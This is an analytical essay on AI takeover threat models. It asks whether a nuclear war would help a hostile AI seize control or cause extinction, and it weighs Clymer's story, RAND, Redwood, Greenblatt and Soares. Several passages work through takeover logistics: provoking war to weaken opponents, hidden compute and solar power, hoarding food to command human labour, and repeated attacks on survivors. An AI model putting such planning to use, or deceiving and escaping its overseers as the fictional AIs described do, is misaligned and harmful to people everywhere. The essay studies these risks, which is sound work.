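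The evidence for ranking AI above nuclear war is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap. Ord's figure for AI works out to about 1 in 950 a year, far above even the calculation's most pessimistic result for nuclear war. With Grilo's much lower figure for AI, the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk falls from 1.7 million to about 9,400 in the mildest case, and in the most pessimistic case the nuclear risk is slightly higher. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how dangerous AI is, which can't be determined from nuclear winter models.

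A difference in method also inflates Grilo's ratio. He uses the record of past wars to lower his nuclear estimate but makes no similar adjustment to his AI estimate. For AI, he starts with the 1 in a million annual extinction risk typical of mammals and raises it tenfold by judgement. The spending comparison is also uncertain because it relies on a guess that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. A reader also objected that government money cannot replace private donations, because donors can pay for work that governments won't fund, such as lobbying governments.

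Shulman agrees that AI should come first but thinks that estimates of direct extinction miss most of the danger from nuclear war. He worries, for example, that a war that ruined Russia and the NATO economies could leave China to dominate the development of powerful AI, which he thinks would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Grilo answers that he has seen people do this before, moving on to vaguer dangers once someone shows that the clearer ones are small. He may be right about that, but a vague danger can still be large, and he is only guessing that this one is tiny.

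The two risks also overlap. Some forecasters in the tournament included nuclear wars started by AI in their nuclear estimates, and a writer on AI takeover would count the same wars under AI. Adding the two estimates would count those wars twice, but counting them only under AI would understate the risk of nuclear war.

Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* objects to treating AI and nuclear attack as equivalent threats, warning that this encourages the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The warning applies most clearly when someone uses a ranking of the two disasters to decide which to risk.

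### Yudkowsky's comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and unusually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called in Time magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide ban on training very large AI models. He wrote that countries should be willing to enforce it with air strikes on illegal data centres. He did not propose starting a nuclear war, but he thought countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop such training. He reasoned that unchecked AI would almost certainly kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would leave survivors.

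Suppose enforcing the ban lowers the chance of extinction through AI by *r* and raises the chance of nuclear war by *p*, and a war has a chance *q* of causing extinction. If only extinction matters, the ban is worth the risk when *r* is greater than *p* × *q*. With *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 1 in 310, the most pessimistic result above, the ban has to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.03 percentage points. If unrecoverable collapse also counts, and a war had a 5 percent chance of causing either outcome, the figure would rise to 0.5 points.

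The result is very different if we count the lives of people alive today. A war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere would leave about 80 percent of people without food, so a 10 percent chance of one would be worth taking only if the ban lowered the risk from AI by more than 8 percentage points. With 27 Tg of soot, the threshold is about 2 points. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. For most of that range, even a ban that removed this risk completely would not justify a 10 percent chance of the larger war.

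Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on believing that AI is very likely to kill everyone and that losing all future generations is far worse than the deaths of several billion people. Someone who believes both could accept the Rutgers models in full and still agree with him. Vermeer holds neither view as strongly. He thinks fear of extinction through AI is not absurd, but he opposes shutting AI down because doing so would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger.

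Even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, *r* might be small. Destroying a data centre might delay a project by only a few years, and other countries might hide their work or speed it up. If the strikes led to a nuclear war, the survivors might build the same technology later, with less trust between governments and less money for safety. A war that killed billions of people and only postponed the danger would be a poor trade, however low the chance that it killed everyone.

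## What could a nuclear war do for an AI takeover short of killing everyone?

A nuclear war that left survivors could still help an AI take control of the world by destroying governments, armies and industries that might otherwise stop it. But it would also destroy many of the power stations, factories and computers that AI now needs. The war would help most if the AI had already prepared its own power, machines and workers, but an AI that could do that might not need a war.

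### The war as a first stage

The fullest account of a war used this way is Clymer's short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls it his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and thinks his guesses are probably "wildly off". In the story, an AI called U3 plans to attack humanity but expects the surviving armed forces to strike back at its bases, so it wants the United States and China to weaken each other first. U3 hopes for a nuclear war, but the fighting stays conventional. Within two weeks, both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and airbases are worn down.

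Later events in the story suggest how an earlier nuclear war could have helped U3. When Russia surrenders to U3, the United States and China fire their nuclear missiles at Russian cities and destroy much of the infrastructure U3 has just gained. An earlier war would have used up many of those weapons and killed many of the people able to launch them. Some weapons would probably have remained, because many warheads are in storage and submarines at sea are hard to find.

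An AI might also want to stop rival AIs. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that about 100 teams would build AI as capable as people within two years of one another, typically about a week apart. An AI that had just escaped its makers would have little time before the next one appeared, and a global catastrophe might be the quickest way to stop the other teams. They think an AI only slightly cleverer than people could use nuclear war for this because it is a relatively simple method. They also suggest that an AI's operators might release it during a war, hoping it would help them win.

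The one-week gap is only a guess, but the argument would still hold if a few projects were months apart. A more serious problem is that the war would also harm the AI it was meant to help. Turchin and Denkenberger expect people to hunt an escaped AI by shutting down the internet, turning off electricity worldwide or even launching nuclear strikes. A large nuclear war could do much of this damage even if nobody knew the AI had escaped.

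War could also divide the survivors. In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems announce that they are the world's new government. More than a few percent of people, but less than half, accept them. A world war follows, though not specifically a nuclear one, and the AIs' human supporters win. The AIs gain an army because people are already divided over whether to accept them. A nuclear war between states would instead leave people hating other countries. That would make it harder for them to unite against an AI, but it would not make them support one.

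An AI that had no part in the war might benefit from it too. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) distinguishes between enough power to dominate the world and enough to cause a catastrophe, defined as one that could kill ten million or more people. An AI could be able to cause such a catastrophe but be far too weak to rule afterwards. The resulting disorder could still make it harder for governments to cooperate and plan ahead, so a later AI project might go out of control and do even more damage.

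### The example of Rotterdam

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone and judged that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI could take control with far fewer deaths. People who seize power by force seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist that the rest give in. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one for every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

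This is a good reason not to treat RAND's answer as reassurance about takeover. But the Dutch surrender is a poor guide to what would happen after a nuclear war.

The ratio leaves out most of the reasons the Dutch surrendered. German troops had already invaded, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. A German army then occupied the country, and Dutch civil servants kept running it under German orders. The bombing worked because a functioning state was ready to take over, whereas an AI with no soldiers or robots could not occupy a country.

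A surrender also requires someone who can order it, as the Dutch commander could when he told his troops to stop fighting. A nuclear war would kill many leaders and cut off others from their forces, so in some countries nobody might have the authority to surrender. Survivors who blamed another country for the war would have no reason to surrender to an AI.

Bombing has often failed to produce a surrender without an invasion. Allied bombing burned Hamburg in July 1943, but Germany fought on for almost two more years, until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Japan fits the Observatory's argument better, because it surrendered within days of the atomic bombings, before anyone had invaded its main islands. But the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, the emperor could still order his armies to stop, and American troops were ready to occupy the country.

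The Observatory suggests that an AI might also manipulate people through social media, or steal money and use it to hire people. These methods need working networks and banks, which a large nuclear war would destroy in much of the world. An AI that relied on these methods might lose influence after the war.

### Takeover without a war

Several writers think an AI could take over with few deaths or none. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI able to build its own advanced machines could probably take over without killing anyone. Sotala describes a gradual takeover in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so is profitable, until they depend on it completely.

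*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that a takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill on a large scale, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. Killing most people could also help an AI keep power it had only partly secured, but killing fewer might let it keep human allies while it still needed them. The notes give a guess that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, leaving aside cases where the AI's later industrial growth causes extinction. They describe the whole subject as very speculative.

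If this is right, a nuclear war would be most useful to a fairly weak AI, which is also the kind most likely to depend on human industry. But there seems to be no detailed study of how a nuclear war would affect an AI's chances of taking control. Clymer wrote fiction, Turchin and Denkenberger give nuclear war only a few sentences, and RAND studied it as a means of extinction.

### Power stations, chips and repair crews

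A large war would hit many of the places where AI hardware is made and used. Northern Virginia, next to Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and Rodriguez expects Washington to burn even in a war aimed mainly at nuclear forces. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and would be at the centre of many possible wars between the United States and China. A single company in the Netherlands, a NATO member, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Data centres far from any explosion could still lose their electricity, cooling water or repair crews.

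AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power plants that AI depends on, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too. A nuclear war would leave people alive, but many power plant workers would be dead, hungry or looking after their families.

For similar reasons, RAND's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it could survive without human maintainers. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. RAND's 2025 report found that if enough people died in an epidemic, the infrastructure AI currently uses "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable. The report also found that an AI would need human help or generally capable robots to do physical work. A shutdown would probably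 be more likely in a nuclear war, which would damage the machines as well as kill the people who maintain them.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sets out a stricter test in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She calls AI "self-sufficient" if it has the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour, physical or mental. If a plague killed every human, self-sufficient AI could repair its own equipment and keep its power stations running.

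No evidence published by late 2026 suggests that any AI is close to passing this test. Factories had fewer than 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, and most did fixed tasks and needed people to repair them. Much of the progress in AI during 2025 and 2026 was in work done on a computer, such as programming, which does little to help with physical repairs such as fixing a turbine. Direct evidence is scarce, though, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on how long a data centre and its power supply could run with no people on site or delivering parts.

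An AI might need much less than the whole economy if it started small. One thought experiment imagines a very capable AI running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and eventually the robots build more robots. This might fail if a capable AI needs far more computing power. If controlling each robot took thousands of the best chips, the AI could run out of chips to salvage before it learned to make new ones.

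Finding enough electricity might not be the hardest part. Clymer gives U3 hidden computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. A server with eight of these draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 would need about 12.5 megawatts. If solar panels produce an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, U3 would need about 0.3 square kilometres of them, plus batteries. In the weak sunlight of a 150 Tg winter, it would need 0.8 to 1 square kilometre. An AI with money and time could arrange this before the war.

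Failed parts would be harder to replace. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, half would be gone within seven years. The AI would need to make new ones by then, and modern chip plants rely on specialised chemicals, lenses and machine parts from many countries. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) includes an illustrative takeover story in which the AI prepares by researching robotics and chip manufacturing to rebuild its infrastructure afterwards.

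A war could also prevent a sufficiently capable AI from being built. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimated a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war between great powers, and a 70 percent chance that such a war would delay AI that could transform the economy until after 2043. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the date matters less now, but a war that stopped chip production would hold back any AI that still needed more or better chips.

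### Keeping a human workforce

Until it had enough robots, an AI would need people to work for it. In Clymer's story, U3 secretly builds bases on every major continent and stocks them with computers, batteries, excavators and manufacturing machines. Human recruits set up the production lines under constant surveillance. Robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031, about five years after the attack.

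By early 2027, only 3 percent of people in the story are still alive. One reader objected that so few people could not maintain the industry U3 needs, so it would soon stop working. But 3 percent is about 240 million people, far more than the world's power and chip industries employ. The harder problem would be finding people with the right skills among scattered, hungry survivors and getting them the equipment they needed. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI might need only a few people to build its first infrastructure, but this depends on the AI soon having very advanced technology.

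An AI could feed a large workforce if it had stored food before the war. A million workers would eat about a million tonnes of grain in five years. The AI could also use food to gain power over other survivors, much as U3 offers governments medicine and crops if they surrender. The difficulty would be collecting so much grain without attracting attention and then protecting it during a famine.

### Mild and severe winters

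The amount of soot would affect the people who might resist an AI and the resources it could use. The table compares the smallest and largest amounts that researchers have modelled. The first row uses the famine study by Xia's team.

| | 5 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
| People without food after two years, if nobody adapts | 4% | 80% |
| States able to resist | Most countries outside the war | Few, probably including Australia |
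| Industry and skilled workers | Plentiful outside the war zone | Scarce almost everywhere |
| Loss of sunlight for solar panels at first | about 10% | 60–70% |

After a mild nuclear winter, organised states could still resist. If the war was between the United States and Russia, for example, China could still have a government, an army, nuclear weapons and its own AI companies. The war would have destroyed two of the AI's strongest potential opponents but left a third with few rivals. If China discovered that an AI was trying to take control, it could cut off the AI's power or bomb its data centres. But the AI could keep using the networks, factories and workers in countries that had stayed out of the war.

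A severe nuclear winter would remove most of this resistance, because few governments could keep their armies and police forces together during the famine. It would also ruin the industries that make chips and supply electricity, so an AI that still depended on them might outlast the governments by only months. A self-sufficient AI could survive the collapse, but it would already have so much industrial power that destroying its opponents might add little to its chances of taking over.

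An AI that was only partly self-sufficient might gain most from a nuclear war of intermediate size. With 27 to 47 Tg of soot, many governments would be struggling to keep order, while some industry would probably continue. But such a war would be hard to plan. Without much better information than researchers now have about what would burn and how high the smoke would rise, the AI couldn't tell whether the war would weaken its opponents or destroy its own power supply.

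## Would an AI have to kill the survivors by other means?

If the AI that started a nuclear war was still running afterwards, the survivors' fate would depend on its goals and what it could still do. To kill everyone on purpose, it would have to find people in places the war had not reached. An AI that already controlled the world might not need to find them, because its industry could gradually take the land and sunlight that people need to grow food. It might also leave many people alive, since sparing them would take very few of its resources.

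### How a catastrophe reaches the last people

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three steps: a catastrophe starts, it grows until it affects the whole world, and it then reaches everyone who is left. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it spreads, or be so scattered and well supplied that some of them survive. The probability of extinction is *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

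They describe five ways a catastrophe could complete the last step:

- **Ubiquity:** the cause is everywhere people could live, such as a poison spread through the whole atmosphere.
- **Vector:** people carry the cause with them, as in a pandemic.
- **Agency:** someone deliberately tries to reach everybody.
- **Habitat:** the environment can no longer support people.
- **Capability:** society loses something it needs, such as industry, and the survivors die out later, perhaps after thousands of years.

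The explosions and fallout of a war between states don't fit the first three. Existing arsenals can't cover all habitable land, people don't spread the blast to one another, and states at war have no reason to hunt for farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors set aside the possibility that such a catastrophe would reach everyone by chance, because it would take extraordinary bad luck.

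The remaining categories are habitat and capability risks. If a false alarm leads to a nuclear war and the nuclear winter kills everyone, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it a habitat risk. If a conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers and a later disaster kills the survivors, they call it a capability risk. Both are possible, but earlier sections found them unlikely.

An AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals is an agency risk. Unlike soot from a nuclear war, it can anticipate how people will try to survive and respond to their efforts.

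This could change *e* enormously. Suppose a severe nuclear winter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and an AI that started the war has a 10 percent chance of killing any survivors. The total chance of extinction is then about 10.1 percent, nearly all of it from the AI's later actions. Doubling the danger from the winter would raise the total only to 10.2 percent.

### Follow-up attacks and combined threats

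Vermeer's team at RAND also concluded that the last step would have to be deliberate. Even after society began to collapse, he writes in Scientific American, "follow-up actions would be required to cause full extinction". The team thinks an AI would need four things:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
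4. the ability to keep running without people

According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of them would fail. An AI that managed to start a nuclear war would have shown some of the second and perhaps the third, but the war would make the fourth harder to achieve.

RAND's report adds that a capable attacker would realistically use several methods together. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the report says that a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons also struck the places where people had survived.

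If a 150 Tg nuclear winter starved 80 percent of people and Vermeer's imagined disease then killed 99.99 percent of the survivors, about 160,000 people would remain, still twice the 80,000 at the top of Rodriguez's danger range.

This calculation treats the two threats as independent, which could be wrong in either direction. *No Place to Hide* finds that isolation and self-sufficiency in food help against many kinds of catastrophe, so the same islands might escape both the war and the disease. However, some protections conflict, because survivors of a nuclear winter would want to trade for seed, fuel and medicine, and the ships that brought these could also bring the disease. An attacker that could choose its second weapon could also look for one the survivors were badly prepared for.

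Carl Shulman made a similar distinction in the discussion of Jeffrey Ladish's post. He put the probability that nuclear war "alone and directly" would cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 percent. He treated an all-out war with several kinds of weapons of mass destruction as a separate case, including a war in which a rogue AI took part. He thought nuclear weapons could contribute to extinction in such a war, together with biological weapons and AI. He also mentioned swarms of drones, which might kill people in bunkers.

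Shulman gave no probability for this larger war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues more generally that AI risk comes from interactions between fields such as biology, cyber operations and nuclear weapons, rather than from any one of them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue that two catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction even if neither would alone. A natural disaster is unlikely to strike during the few decades when the survivors are weakest, but a hostile AI that had caused the war and was still running would be much more likely to attack then.

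### How takeover stories end

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, includes an ending in which everyone dies. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels while leaving people alone. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones then kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, quotes this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

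The story can cover the survivors in half a sentence because the first attack kills almost everyone. Buterin thinks such an attack is much less certain to work than the story suggests. If it killed 99.9 percent of people, the drones would have to find 8 million survivors, and if it killed 90 percent, they would have to find 800 million. If the story began with a nuclear war instead, the task would be closer to the second case, since more than a billion people would have food even in the worst modelled nuclear winter.

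Consensus-1 also has its own factories before it attacks, so it doesn't need the people it kills. It has no use for a nuclear war, which could damage those factories. Cityview (2025) quotes the rest of the passage, in which robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival. The victims are still dead by most people's standards, but this shows how an AI might value a record of humanity without keeping any humans alive.

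U3, the AI in Clymer's story, depends on human workers for several years after its attack. An AI in that position would have a reason to keep some survivors alive until it had enough robots to replace them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them whatever its goals were, as long as more resources would help it achieve them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it surrounded the sun with machines to collect light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all for ever.

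The last reason is strong if a takeover leaves industry intact, but much weaker after a nuclear war. Survivors without chip factories or reliable electricity could not build a rival AI, perhaps for centuries. The AI would have more reason to attack an Australia that still had universities and power stations than to attack scattered groups of farmers. Some survivors could therefore be safer from the AI if the war caused collapse, at least until they began to rebuild.

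### An AI in control would have no deadline

All these attacks seem difficult partly because they have to succeed quickly. If 1,000 isolated groups survived a war, and an AI had a 99.9 percent chance of killing each one, it would have only a 37 percent chance of killing them all in one attempt. If it kept control, it could attack the remaining groups again.

If each attack killed 90 percent of survivors and their numbers then grew by 1 percent a year, they would need about 230 years to recover from each one. An AI that attacked once a century would wipe out a population of 800 million in about 1,600 years. This assumes that the same remote groups don't escape every time, but the AI would have centuries to look for them.

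An AI might not have to attack the survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by the volunteer-run site AISafety.info, accepts that many people would survive a nuclear war and that an AI might ignore remote groups that posed no threat. It expects those groups to die later from the side effects of the AI's industry, which could double in size much faster than human economies do. The AI might cover the land with power plants and data centres, heat the surface with waste energy, or collect so much sunlight that little reached the ground.

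In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger compares this to the way humans have driven other species extinct by changing their environment. Most of those species died out because they lost their habitat, not because humans set out to kill them.

How long this would take depends on how fast the industry grew. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, which adds roughly 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. By the usual estimate of how sensitive the climate is, warming the world by about 10 °C would take some 12 watts per square metre, or 300 times today's energy use. An industry that began at today's level of use and doubled every year would reach that point in a little over eight years. If it doubled every twenty years, somewhat faster than human energy use does now, it would take about 165 years.

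Ten degrees of warming would probably not kill everyone, but each further doubling of energy use would add as much heat as all the earlier growth combined. The calculation applies only to energy that would not otherwise have reached the surface, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but they would take up land, and people can't grow crops under wall-to-wall panels.

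Extinction by this route would not require a goal of killing everyone, the first item on Vermeer's list. He writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may well be true of nuclear weapons, disease and the deliberate release of greenhouse gases, where the attacker has to overcome human resistance. It is much less convincing once people can no longer resist, because the AI would no longer have to hide what it was doing and nobody could stop it.

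A takeover of this kind would not need a nuclear war either. After one, though, the survivors would be more exposed, because most would live in the few places where food still grew. An industry that expanded into those places would do more harm than it would if there had been no war.

### Why an AI might spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument left out how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, because leaving the Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion into space by about a month. Soares's own figures also imply a small gain. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre of land would release about ten times as much energy as the sunlight falling there in a day, so burning the whole biosphere would yield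 about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

An AI might gain so little by killing the survivors that even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could be enough to stop it. Christiano points out that humanity would pay far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly income, about $100, to preserve the environment or to avoid killing people whom most of us don't care about. But he also thought a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of causing billions of deaths.

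Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that an AI that has taken over would have about an 85 percent chance of having at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The AI might care about them a little, or it might expect something in return from others who care, such as an alien civilisation it meets later. A more speculative version of this exchange is acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

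A slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month, several AIs racing one another for territory might not risk any delay, or an AI might never act on such a minor goal. Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive would fail for reasons like these at about 20 percent, so it would exist and be sufficient in about 70 percent of takeovers. He also allows some chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the danger further.

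| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Total, as he rounds it | about 25% |

In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Including the cases of extinction, the average death toll is about half of everyone alive. He counts only extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so his total would exclude a very slow displacement.

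Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that did not care about people at all. He thinks making a very capable AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. An AI that cared about something like humans might also replace us with a version it liked better. He did not claim to be certain, and he thought it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens.

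One of Greenblatt's readers accepted the structure of his argument but thought there was only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to spare people. He reasoned that if developers made an AI care about humans for their own sake, they would probably also have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with the middle of that range would lower his 70 percent to about 10 percent.

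Soares did not dispute Christiano's estimate of the resources an AI would give up by sparing humans, so their disagreement is almost entirely about motive. No experiment has shown what an AI with that much power would want, so there is reason to doubt confident answers in either direction, including the claim that everyone would certainly die. This uncertainty also makes statements about "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from AI, hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

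Sparing humanity might also mean sparing very few people. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive could destroy the biosphere and keep some of them in a shelter. After a nuclear winter, survivors might die even if the AI left them alone, because they would need seed, fuel and land that it might be using.

The argument that an AI would spare the survivors is also weakest for the kind of AI that would have most use for a nuclear war. An AI that nobody can threaten would give up little by sparing people. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find it hard to make people harmless without killing them. He considers a war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because gaining a few days on a rival could decide who won. An AI that needed a nuclear war to defeat its opponents would probably be weak or at war with other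 AIs, although it would also be less able to reach every survivor.

### What each path to extinction requires

| Path | What has to be true | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war alone | The winter is much deadlier than the famine model predicts, or civilisation collapses and the survivors later die out | Farming and fishing fail everywhere at once, or recovery never comes |
| Nuclear war, then deliberate killing | The AI wants everyone dead, survives the war, and has machines or human helpers that can reach remote places | Keeping its power and equipment working after the war, and missing nobody |
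| Control, then slow displacement | The AI keeps control, no longer needs human workers, and expands its industry across the Earth | Having no motive, however slight, to leave people somewhere to live |

On the second path, the war would leave the AI further from killing everyone than its death toll suggests. Starving 80 percent of 8 billion people would leave 1.6 billion. To kill them all, the AI would then have to cut the number of survivors by 90 percent about nine times in a row, and the people left would tend to be harder to find each time. An AI that could do this could probably also have killed most of the other 6.4 billion without a nuclear war.
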